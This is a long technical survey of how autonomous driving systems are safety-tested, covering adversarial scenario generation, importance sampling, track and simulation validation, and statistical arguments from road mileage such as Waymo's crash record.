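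A search also depends on its metric changing as tests get closer to a failure. The program can follow a trend, such as the car coming steadily closer to a collision as its speed rises. But if a software error occurs only when another car is in one exact position, the tests around it look normal and there is no trend to follow. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

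In adversarial scenario generation, a program controls one or more other road users to make them collide with the ADS. Collisions are easy to cause if these road users can behave unrealistically, so researchers judge the programs by how realistic the traffic is as well as by how many collisions they cause.

### Using a causal graph to guide the search

A search wastes many runs if it keeps changing vehicles that do not affect the ADS, such as a car in the opposite lane. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* introduces a program called Causal-Fuzzer that tries to avoid this. It works in a loop:

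1. The program runs a scenario and records what happens at each moment. It divides the area around the car into 32 zones and notes which contain another vehicle. It also notes whether the car is accelerating, braking, turning or holding steady, and whether a collision has occurred.
2. An algorithm fits a causal graph to these records. Some arrows lead from occupied zones to the car's actions, and others lead from zones and actions to collisions.
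3. The program keeps the scenario as a basis for new ones if it led to a violation or if its graph differs enough from earlier graphs.
4. It then changes the routes and speeds of other vehicles. Half the time it does so at random. Otherwise, it is more likely to change vehicles with a large estimated effect on the ADS. In one example, a car in the next lane had an effect of 0.73 and an oncoming car only 0.04.

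The graphs also help distinguish collisions that look alike. If Apollo hits a car while accelerating in one run and while braking in another, the two runs may reveal different weaknesses.

The researchers tested Apollo 7.0 in four situations: following a lane, changing lanes, and going straight or turning left at a junction without traffic lights. They compared Causal-Fuzzer with random testing and two earlier search programs, AV-Fuzzer and DoppelTest. Each method ran twice for ten hours in each situation. The table gives the averages.

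| Method | Violations found | Distinct causal patterns among them | Scenarios run until the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 7.5 | 5.6 | 79 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 36.4 | 6.8 | 93 |
| DoppelTest | 42.4 | 5.5 | 72 |
| Causal-Fuzzer | 98.4 | 12.9 | 32 |

These are not 98 separate defects in Apollo, because a violation could be a collision that another car caused or a failure to reach the destination. The count of distinct patterns also favours Causal-Fuzzer, because the count measures the same kind of graph that the program uses to choose its tests. Two runs per situation are too few to rule out luck. When Apollo had to change lanes, Causal-Fuzzer needed 69 scenarios to find a failure, while AV-Fuzzer needed 27 and random testing 31. The researchers attribute this to the fact that every nearby vehicle mattered in that situation, so the estimated effects hardly differed at first.

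The causal information seems to help, however. When the researchers replaced the causal choice of vehicles with random changes, the average number of violations fell from 98.4 to 52.6.

The graphs may not show real causes, because the algorithm assumes linear effects and continuous random variation, while the variables here are all yes-or-no. An error in the graph does less damage than one in an expert-drawn causal model that a team uses to decide which tests to skip, because each violation still has to occur in the simulator. A bad graph mostly wastes computing time, though it could also steer the search away from a failure.

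### Changing the vehicle that kept a scene safe

In *CounterScene*, Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026) start from a recorded scene in which nothing went wrong and ask what would have happened if the vehicle that kept the scene safe had behaved differently. In one example, a driver on a side road waits for the test car to pass. In the altered version, that driver pulls out and the test car has to brake hard.

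To choose the vehicle, the program scores each one whose path conflicts with the test car's. If the paths cross, the score is the relative speed divided by the difference in arrival times plus 0.5. A vehicle with a relative speed of 10 m/s that reaches the crossing point 1.5 seconds after the test car scores 10 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 5. If it arrived 4.5 seconds after the test car, it would score 2. For vehicles in the same lane, the score is the closing speed divided by the smallest distance between them.

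The program then generates new paths with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it step by step into plausible traffic. During this process, the program pulls the chosen vehicle towards the point of conflict and reduces the difference in arrival times. The other vehicles react as the model has learned from recorded traffic.

Jing and colleagues compared CounterScene with five other generators on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving. In simulations of 8 to 10 seconds, CounterScene produced a collision in 22.7% of cases. CCDiff, which the researchers treat as the strongest competitor, did so in 12.3%, and STRIVE, another generator, in 15.3%. CounterScene's paths also stayed closest to the recorded ones. The researchers generated 16 versions of each scene with every method and kept the most dangerous, so 22.7% is not the chance of a collision in a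 single run.

CounterScene's advantage in collisions did not carry over to nuPlan, a second dataset that none of the generators had been trained on. CounterScene and CCDiff tied at a 40.2% collision rate after 7 seconds, and CCDiff was ahead at 3 and 5 seconds. CounterScene's paths were still more realistic.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed only the rule for choosing the vehicle. Collisions occurred in 11.0% of cases with their rule and 10.0% with a random choice, a difference too small to mean much with 100 scenes. But the average deviation from the recorded paths was about 30% smaller with their rule. The rule therefore seems to make the scenes more realistic, but not clearly more dangerous. Shrinking the difference in arrival times had a larger effect on collisions, as the rate fell from 11.0% to 7.5% without it.

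The scoring rule uses only speeds, distances and arrival times to identify a vehicle that could plausibly have caused a crash. It does not test whether a change to another vehicle would have had the same effect. Investigators of a recorded crash ask a similar question, working backward from the crash, but they need a more definite answer. The experiments compare generators with each other, so they provide little evidence about any particular ADS. If an ADS crashed in one of these scenes, its makers would have found a possible failure, but they would still need to know how often real drivers fail to yield in that way.

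### Estimating a failure rate with importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to simulate traffic situations in the same proportions as they occur on the road and count the failures. For a rare failure with probability *p* per run, the relative error of the estimate after *n* runs is about 1/√(*np*). A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, this takes about 100 million runs.

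Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous situations more common in the experiment and then correcting for it. Each run gets a weight:

weight = probability of the situation on the road / probability of the situation in the experiment

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs.

Suppose engineers change the simulated traffic so that one run in ten fails, and that all failed runs have nearly the same weight. This weight must be about 1/100,000, because failures are 100,000 times as common in the experiment as on the road. In 900 runs, the engineers can expect about 90 failures, which gives an estimate of 90 × (1/100,000) / 900, or one in a million. The relative error is √(0.9 / (900 × 0.1)), or 10%, a precision that would take 100 million runs without the changed traffic.

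The method works only if the experiment can produce every situation in which the ADS might fail. Suppose that of every ten failures on the road, six involve a car cutting in and four involve a pedestrian behind a van. If the altered traffic contains no hidden pedestrians, the estimate will settle at 0.6 in a million instead of 1 in a million. The results would not reveal the mistake, because the calculated error would still be about 10%, reflecting only the variation among the runs that took place.

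Including a few hidden pedestrians does not solve the problem. If the pedestrian failure occurs once in a million runs of the experiment, 900 runs will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will again be too low. If it does occur, its weight is 0.4, and that single run raises the estimate to more than 400 times the true rate. The method is unbiased because these errors cancel out over many repeated experiments, but any one experiment will nearly always give a figure that is too low.

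A search for failures can show engineers which situations to make more common in the experiment, such as one where the vehicle hits a hidden pedestrian. This does not protect them against failures that neither the search nor the sampling reaches.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Importance sampling becomes difficult in real traffic because each run contains many decisions. Every surrounding car may change speed or lane ten times a second, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all these decisions. If a program alters many of the decisions, the weights vary so much that a few runs dominate the estimate.

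*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which most of the traffic behaves normally. A neural network decides when one selected car should make a dangerous manoeuvre, and with what probability. The normal behaviour is based on recordings of real traffic. Sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit supply such data for simulations of Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan, according to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023).

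The network learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward. Crashes are so rare that most of the training data contain nothing useful. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded every time step that was unlikely to be followed soon by a crash, and trained on the remaining "dense" data. In a preliminary experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress.

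The researchers checked the method against ordinary simulation on a simulated two-lane motorway. They found a crash rate of 1.58 per 10 million in about 234 million ordinary tests. In the altered traffic, 3.2 tests in 1,000 ended in a crash, and after weighting, the estimated crash rate agreed with the ordinary one. To get within 30% of the true rate with reasonable confidence, ordinary simulation needed 190 million tests, while the new method needed an average of 91,000.

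One variant of the training gave an estimate that was too low, although it seemed to be working because it made crashes increasingly frequent during training. Feng and colleagues could see the error because they knew the correct value from the ordinary tests. A team that uses importance sampling because those tests are impractical could not check its estimate this way.

Feng and colleagues drove a Lincoln equipped with Autoware, an open-source driving system, on real test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. They needed 156 tests on a highway track and 117 at Mcity. Ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million on each track to reach the same precision, so nobody could confirm the two estimated failure rates. The experiments varied only the road layout and the other vehicles, not weather or light, so the estimates could not include failures that depend on conditions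 such as low sun.

### The Behavioral Safety Assessment

The Michigan researchers have since built the method into a test that an independent body could apply to any driving system without access to its software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its two components. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test for humans, and the Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (October 2026), reports the results. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), already covers simulation and track tests, so the tested software may be well out of date.

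The competency test covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. For each skill, the researchers chose cases of low, medium and high risk, based on how hard the car would have to brake compared with how hard human drivers brake. They ran each case three times, and the system failed the skill if it had a collision in any run.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It avoided every pedestrian at a crosswalk, but when pedestrians crossed elsewhere, it hit them in 79% of runs. The researchers had bypassed Autoware's sensors and given it the exact positions of everything around it, so these collisions came from its planning and not from a failure to detect anyone. For the skills it passed, the reported confidence is 95%. But the calculation assumes no hidden failures in cases close to one the system has passed, which is part of what a test is supposed to find out.

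To estimate the crash rate, Liu and colleagues simulated about 3,500 laps of Mcity in realistic traffic. Simulated drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle for a while, and the researchers adjusted how often this happens until the types of crash matched real statistics. The simulated human drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement is weaker evidence that the simulation is realistic because the researchers had tuned it to crash data.

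Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. At about one crash every 330 miles, ordinary simulation could estimate the crash rate with a 10% error after about 33,000 miles. It would need about 33 million miles for a system that crashes as rarely as a human, and only such a system would really test the new method.

The program may also work less well with a better system, because it identifies dangerous manoeuvres by estimating how likely a crash would be if a typical human were driving the test car. Situations that humans handle easily stay at their ordinary frequency, even if the ADS handles them badly, so failures peculiar to the ADS could be as hard to find as in ordinary simulation.

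The laps did reveal specific faults. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also did not yield its right of way when aggressive drivers entered a roundabout, which led to several crashes. In a third case, it stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights. The Autoware manual already listed that limitation.

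The tests on real vehicles were much smaller. A Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, which a human driver has to supervise, faced a dummy car turning left across its path and a dummy child crossing the road. It passed all five cases of each. These ten passes are encouraging but weak evidence, because a system that failed one such case in five would still have about an 11% chance of passing ten in a row. A Lincoln with Autoware also drove laps at Mcity among virtual vehicles, again without using its own sensors to detect them. In one lap, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. Neither vehicle drove enough on the track for Liu and colleagues to estimate a crash rate from these tests.

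### Collisions that no driver could have avoided

An adversarial program may cause a collision that the ADS could not have avoided, which reveals no defect that engineers could fix. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an ADS should tolerate a certain amount of misbehaviour by other road users, and that failing to do so is a functional insufficiency. They treat the car as having left its ODD if another road user behaves worse than that. This leaves open how much misbehaviour an ADS should tolerate.

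In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) answer this with a simulated careful driver. They record a collision between the ADS and an adversary, then replay it with the adversary on the same path and the careful driver controlling the test car's speed. If the careful driver avoids the collision, they attribute the original collision to the ADS.

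Xiao and colleagues' own generator, CARS, picks the vehicle that poses the greatest threat and can switch to another during the run. It learns to approach the ADS in ways that end in a collision, first from recorded traffic and then by reinforcement learning. They compared it with three other generators on city traffic from nuScenes, using three of the driver models that researchers have applied to UN Regulation 157. The table gives the share of each generator's collisions that each driver model would have avoided.

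| Generator | Fuzzy Safety Model | "Competent and careful" driver | Responsibility-Sensitive Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| Rule-based interception | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |

A team that counted every STRIVE collision as a defect would therefore be wrong about more than 90% of them by this standard. For CARS, all three driver models would have avoided 73.8% of the collisions, and none would have avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, the result depends on which model the team chooses.

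The replay probably overstates how well the careful driver avoids collisions. The adversary adjusts its path to hit the ADS in the original run, but in the replay it repeats that path even if the test car is no longer there. A careful driver who brakes slightly earlier may therefore escape, whereas a real aggressive driver might have adjusted again. Some of the 88.7% may have been harder to avoid than the replay suggests.

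Other features of the replay have the opposite effect and may make avoidable collisions look unavoidable. The careful driver can brake but not steer, even when a small swerve would have prevented the collision. This matters most where vehicles approach from the side. At German roundabouts, the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided only 57.5% of the collisions that CARS generated. The replay also starts with the test car already in the situation, so it cannot show that a careful driver would have slowed down earlier. CARS does not yet cover the hidden pedestrian, because its tests include only vehicles.

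Attribution helps engineers decide what to fix, but their estimate of residual risk should still include unavoidable collisions, because people are injured in those too. The human crash rate includes such collisions, so leaving them out of the ADS's rate would make the system look safer than it is relative to human drivers.

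## How far simulation and track results carry over to the road

A real car may fail more often than its crash rate in a simulator suggests, or in different situations. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, review 235 studies of this difference and distinguish two ways it can mislead engineers. A system that passes a test in simulation but would fail it in reality gives them false confidence, while one that fails only in simulation raises a false alarm, and they may waste time looking for a defect that does not exist.

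### What a simulator has to reproduce

The simulated car has to move like the real one. In the hidden-pedestrian example, the car braked from 40 km/h at 7 m/s² on a dry road and stopped just in time. If the real car manages only 6.4 m/s², it hits the pedestrian. An extra delay of 0.06 seconds before braking would also cause a collision. At 20 km/h, neither error would change the result. A simulator therefore has to be most accurate for tests near the boundary between passing and failing.

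For simulation results to carry over to the road, simulated sensor signals have to cause the same detection errors as real ones. This is hard to judge by eye, because real and synthetic images that look alike can produce different responses in a neural network. Simulated road users also have to react plausibly to the automated driving system. A real pedestrian who notices the car may step back behind a van, while a simulated one may keep walking. To estimate a failure rate, engineers also need to know how often each situation occurs on the road.

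### Types of simulation

Engineers can mix real and simulated parts in several ways:

| Method | Real parts | Simulated parts |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Sensor signals, the car's motion, traffic |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The car's computer or other components | The signals these components receive |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A moving car | Traffic, and usually the sensor signals |
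| Mixed reality | A moving car and most of its sensor data | Objects added to the sensor data |

Hardware-in-the-loop tests can reveal delays on the car's own computer that a test on an office workstation would miss. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that terms like "hardware-in-the-loop" do not fully specify which parts of a test are real. For instance, the Lincoln in the Michigan track tests was a real car, but its sensors did not have to detect the virtual traffic.

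Engineers can also replay recorded drives. The sensor data are then real, but the recording cannot respond to what the ADS does. If the ADS brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the recorded car behind does not slow down in response, and the camera images show the view from a place the ADS has not reached.

A learned world model is meant to overcome this. It is a neural network, trained on recorded drives, that generates what the sensors would register if the car did something different. Waymo has announced one that generates data for several sensors and lets engineers control the scene. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that matching the recordings does not show that such a model is right once the ADS leaves the recorded path. They want tests of new viewpoints, of other road users' reactions, and of whether the generated data are consistent over time and between sensors.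 They also want the test data kept separate from the data used to train the simulator or the ADS. If the simulator and the ADS were trained on the same drives, the same rare events could be missing from both.

### The same tests in simulation and in reality

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the same scenario in a simulator and on a track in California. A Lincoln running the Apollo driving software turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated in the road and walked on. The team simulated 1,294 versions on a detailed virtual copy of the track, varying when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. About 2% of the versions were unsafe, meaning the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The team then did 23 runs on the track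 with a dummy, covering two versions that had been unsafe in simulation and five that had been safe.

| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Safe | 1 run | 14 runs |

Simulation was clearly useful for choosing track tests, and one of the five reproduced failures was a collision. But with only eight runs of two versions, the true share of simulated failures that reproduce on the track could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths, even if the runs were independent.

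In the single case of false confidence, a near miss, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy on the track, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. One version classed as robustly safe had a smaller simulated distance, 5.45 metres, yet stayed safe in all three track runs, so simulated distance was a poor guide to safety. The near-miss version's start times and walking distances were a better clue, because they were close to those of unsafe versions. The team had classed it as marginal for that reason.

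Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, investigated which part of a simulation causes such differences. They drove a model car around indoor tracks with stationary obstacles, and copied the car and tracks in a simulator. They tested an end-to-end neural network, which turned camera images into driving commands, and a modular system, which located obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor and then planned a path. The table shows how many runs ended with the car leaving its lane or hitting an obstacle.

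| System and course | Real car | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The software-in-the-loop tests showed too many failures in the first row and too few in the second and third. Using a real car did not improve the result for the end-to-end system on the difficult course, because the system still received simulated images. The mixed-reality tests matched the real number of failures in every case.

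The simulated car also moved wrongly. Its left turns had a radius 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. But perception mattered more. When the researchers gave the modular system the exact positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs on the difficult course, both in reality and in simulation. Its failures in reality had therefore come from perception, which the simulator had made too easy.

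These results come from a model car and a handful of runs. The end-to-end system had been trained only on real images of one room, so simulated images were unfamiliar to it. A full-size car with better sensors might show a smaller difference. Still, the experiment shows that the same simulator can be too strict on one course and too lenient on another, so engineers cannot correct for its errors with a fixed safety margin.

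### Comparing synthetic and real collisions

Even if each simulated crash is physically plausible, the set as a whole may look nothing like real crashes. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, compared 1,049 simulated collisions with 282 real ones. The simulated collisions came from DeepScenario, a public dataset built by searching for situations in which Apollo would crash on a virtual map of San Francisco. The real ones came from reports manufacturers filed in California about vehicles in autonomous mode.

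| Feature of the collision | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Darkness, with street lights | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| Rear-end collision | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

DeepScenario used clear and rainy weather equally often and recorded similar numbers of crashes in each, which suggests that rain hardly affected driving in the simulator. Neurohr found the same in CARLA, a different simulator. DeepScenario's lead author told Song and colleagues that the simulator could not represent snow or roadworks, and that a collision could throw a vehicle into the air abnormally.

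The simulated collisions were similar to the real ones on another measure, but it compared only five features, such as weather and collision type, so two crashes could count as identical even if their speeds and causes differed. Engineers can still use DeepScenario to find failures worth investigating, but the proportions in its data do not show which dangers matter most on the road.

### How engineers assess a simulator's credibility

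Running every scenario in reality would defeat the purpose of simulation, so engineers validate a simulator on a sample of tests and argue that it is also accurate for other scenarios. *Exiting the Simulation* (2022) discusses two questions that can help support this argument: how the perception software's performance on synthetic scenes relates to its performance on real ones, and how the effects of the car's control commands in the simulator relate to their effects in the world.

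*Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check whether perception failures found in simulation also occur on real data. The method searches labelled recordings of real drives for scenes that match a simulated failure. If the perception software also fails on those scenes, the failure is probably genuine. The method needs no test track, but a rare scenario may have no match in the recordings.

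To check motion, engineers can compare the paths of the real and simulated cars. Fremont and colleagues worked out when the dummy had actually moved in four of their track runs, then re-simulated each run five times with that timing. They compared the paths using the Skorokhod metric, which gives the largest deviation between two paths in space or time. The real and simulated paths differed by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while repeated simulations of the same run differed by about 1 to 4. The team concluded that the simulator could produce similar runs but was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

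Engineers then need to decide how much error is acceptable. Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues, in *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation*, compare simulated tests with proving-ground tests. According to Song and colleagues' summary of the method, a simulation is valid if its error stays within a tolerance based on the proving-ground results. This tolerance can be very loose if the physical tests vary a lot. In five track runs of one version of Fremont's scenario, the smallest distance to the pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. A simulator could predict either a close pass or a very wide one and stay within that range.

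In 2022, Koopmann and colleagues knew of no widely applicable validity metric that came with a threshold. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual with physical tests and justifying any use of the simulator beyond the scenarios compared. Draft guidance for the new UN regulation also covers frameworks for assessing simulation credibility. One proposal for it would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests virtually, provided the tests are within the scope and capability of the simulation tools (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). At a May 2026 workshop on virtual testing, the points still needing agreement included uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026).

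An assessment can also leave out part of the car. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, lets manufacturers assume perfect perception and simplify the vehicle's dynamics in its virtual tests. This is reasonable for testing how a car responds to a hazard it has detected. But a test with perfect perception would have missed every failure of the modular system in the model-car experiment.

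### When the simulator matches the data but gives the wrong answer

A simulator can reproduce recorded data and still respond wrongly when an engineer changes a condition. Such a simulator is observationally but not interventionally equivalent to reality. In the camera example from Gansch and colleagues, suppose a simulator leaves out the weather and makes the camera miss objects as often as in the recordings at each level of brightness. If an engineer sets the brightness to high in every scene, the simulator gives the 4.8% miss rate observed at high brightness, but the correct rate is 5.85%.

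Koopmann and colleagues point out that observational equivalence is a prerequisite for interventional equivalence. Comparing a simulator with recordings can therefore reveal faults but cannot fully confirm that the simulator is valid. They also suggest calculating a causal effect from simulated data with several valid adjustment sets. If the causal graph is correct, every set should give the same effect, so different results probably mean the simulator has a fault.

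A simulator could also pass this check and still be wrong, for example if its black ice reduces friction by only half the correct amount and so produces the same wrong result with every set. A more direct test is to make the same change on the track and in the simulator, such as wetting the road, and compare how much the car's performance changes in each.

Deploying new driving software is an intervention in traffic. If the software brakes earlier or leaves smaller gaps than the drivers in the recordings, other road users will face behaviour that the recordings do not contain. A traffic model that reproduces the recordings perfectly may still predict these road users' reactions badly.

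### What track tests add and what they lack

A track test uses real sensors, tyres, brakes and computers, so nobody has to model them. It can also reveal things the simulator's makers overlooked. In the Californian comparison, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not accurately model the effects of a slight uphill slope.

The main drawback is the small number of runs. Fremont and colleagues report that about eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day to do around 25 runs. The equipment also limited which failures they could test. They left out one group of unsafe versions of the scenario because it was harder to reproduce on the track. They also had to start the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown, because its platform could not react to the car's distance.

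The pedestrian dummy moved in a straight line at a fixed speed, and it could not make eye contact or jump back. The test streets had fresh surfaces, clear lane markings and a speed limit below 30 mph. A car that passes these tests may still fail on a worn road or when a real pedestrian does something unexpected. Track tests also contain few surprises, because testers plan each situation.

### How much of the evidence can simulation carry?

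Those who want simulation to carry most of the evidence can point out that no track could accommodate the thousands of variations that a large ODD requires. Simulation also does not have to be perfect to be useful. Sim2Val, a method that Lambertenghi and colleagues discuss, uses paired physical and simulated tests to improve estimates of real-world performance. It relies on control variates, a standard statistical technique:

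estimate = *R* + *b* × (*S*<sub>all</sub> − *S*<sub>paired</sub>)

*R* is the average real result in the paired tests, *S*<sub>paired</sub> is the average simulated result in the same tests, and *S*<sub>all</sub> is the average over many more simulations. The factor *b* depends on how closely the real and simulated results vary together. With unlimited simulation and the best value of *b*, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − *ρ*² times its original value, where *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated results. To match the precision of 100 physical tests alone, a team needs 19 paired tests if *ρ* is 0.9 and 75 if *ρ* is 0.5.

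The argument against relying on simulation concerns rare failures. If none of the paired tests contains a failure, they cannot show whether the simulator predicts failures correctly. More simulation does not help, because every run repeats the same modelling errors. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 simulated passes would be failures on the track, a team would need to repeat about 3,000 simulated passes on the track without a single failure. At 25 runs a day, that would take 120 days for one class of scenario. Without such evidence, even a million simulated passes cannot support a claim that the real car fails less than once in 1,000 such situations.

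The comparisons so far support relying on simulation more for planning than for perception. But even planning results do not always carry over to the road. Apollo's planner caused the near miss in California, although that version had passed its simulation tests.

Better tests that pair simulated and real runs could settle how far to rely on simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that report all four combinations of passing and failing in simulation and reality, with separate results for routine scenarios and those near the boundary. Such data are scarce. Of the 235 studies in their review, 107 compared sensor data or perception, but only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. The comparisons also need updating, because a retrained network or a new sensor can change which simulation errors matter.

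## What crash records from public roads show

Crash records from public roads involve real cars, traffic and pedestrians, so engineers do not have to argue that a simulator or a dummy was realistic enough. But serious crashes are rare even among human drivers, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before its record is strong evidence of how safe it is.

### How many miles a fleet needs

Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash in every mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* × *n* is about 3. After *n* miles without a fatal crash, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n* per mile. The 95% means that a car with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a record, not that this car has a 95% chance of being safe.

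In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to calculate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet matches the human injury rate.

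A very safe car can still fail the test by chance. If its death rate per mile were a fifth of human drivers', it would have about a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles.

Proving a modest improvement takes much longer, because engineers have to distinguish two similar rates. Suppose the car's true death rate is 20% below the human one. The car would have about 43 deaths over a distance in which human drivers would have 54. Random variation in a count of 43 is about 6.6 (its square root), and a 95% test requires a gap of 1.645 times that, or 11 deaths. Human drivers have 54 deaths in about 5 billion miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) quotes Kalra and Paddock's own result as 4.97 billion. Over that distance, the car still has only about a 50% chance of passing, because its actual number of deaths is roughly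 as likely to be above 43 as below.

### Counting what engineers knew beforehand

These calculations ignore anything known about the car before its first mile. Bayesian statistics can include earlier evidence by starting from a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updating it with the results. But when failures are very rare, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

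Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the death rate is no higher than our target". The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits the statement. If there have been no deaths, this prior assumes that the rate is either exactly at the target *ε*, with probability *θ*, or just above the limit *p* that the maker wants to rule out. After *n* miles:

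confidence = *θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

In their example, the limit is the human death rate and the target is a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the target puts the odds at 9 to 1. Over 69 million miles, a car at the target has a 99% chance of causing no deaths, and a car at the limit has a 47% chance. Driving that distance without a death therefore raises the odds to about 19 to 1, or 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock require four times as many miles. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles to reach 95%.

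The reduction in required miles comes entirely from the 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, which has to be justified before the car has driven on the road. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, the record of similar systems, and a simple backup system that engineers can verify separately. If perception was easier in the simulator than it is on the road, the 90% is too high and 69 million miles are too few.

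The method also requires many more miles after a death. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles with one death on record, the confident assessor needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a conventional prior that treats all rates as equally likely. Under the least favourable prior, the car is now either practically perfect or just over the limit, and a death is far more likely in the second case.

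Poor records can also undermine the calculation. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. They show that if the logs don't record which type of failure occurred, even cautious use of the data can make the software look safer than it is.

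### When the software or the city changes

Every calculation so far assumes that the car and its conditions stay the same, but makers update their software frequently. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that road tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. If the system uses machine learning, the paper argues, data from older versions are probably unusable, because nobody can explain the models well enough to show that the old results still apply.

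Zhao and colleagues calculate how many new miles an updated system must drive if the old version has covered 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, no new miles are needed. At 99% confidence, the new version needs 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed, because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met its target but has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

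The same reasoning applies when a car moves to a new city or season. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which a car has driven through winter and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer scenarios.

### Waymo's record

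Since 2021, the US road safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. The order does not require them to report mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives Waymo's comparison with human drivers, in crashes per million miles.

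| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
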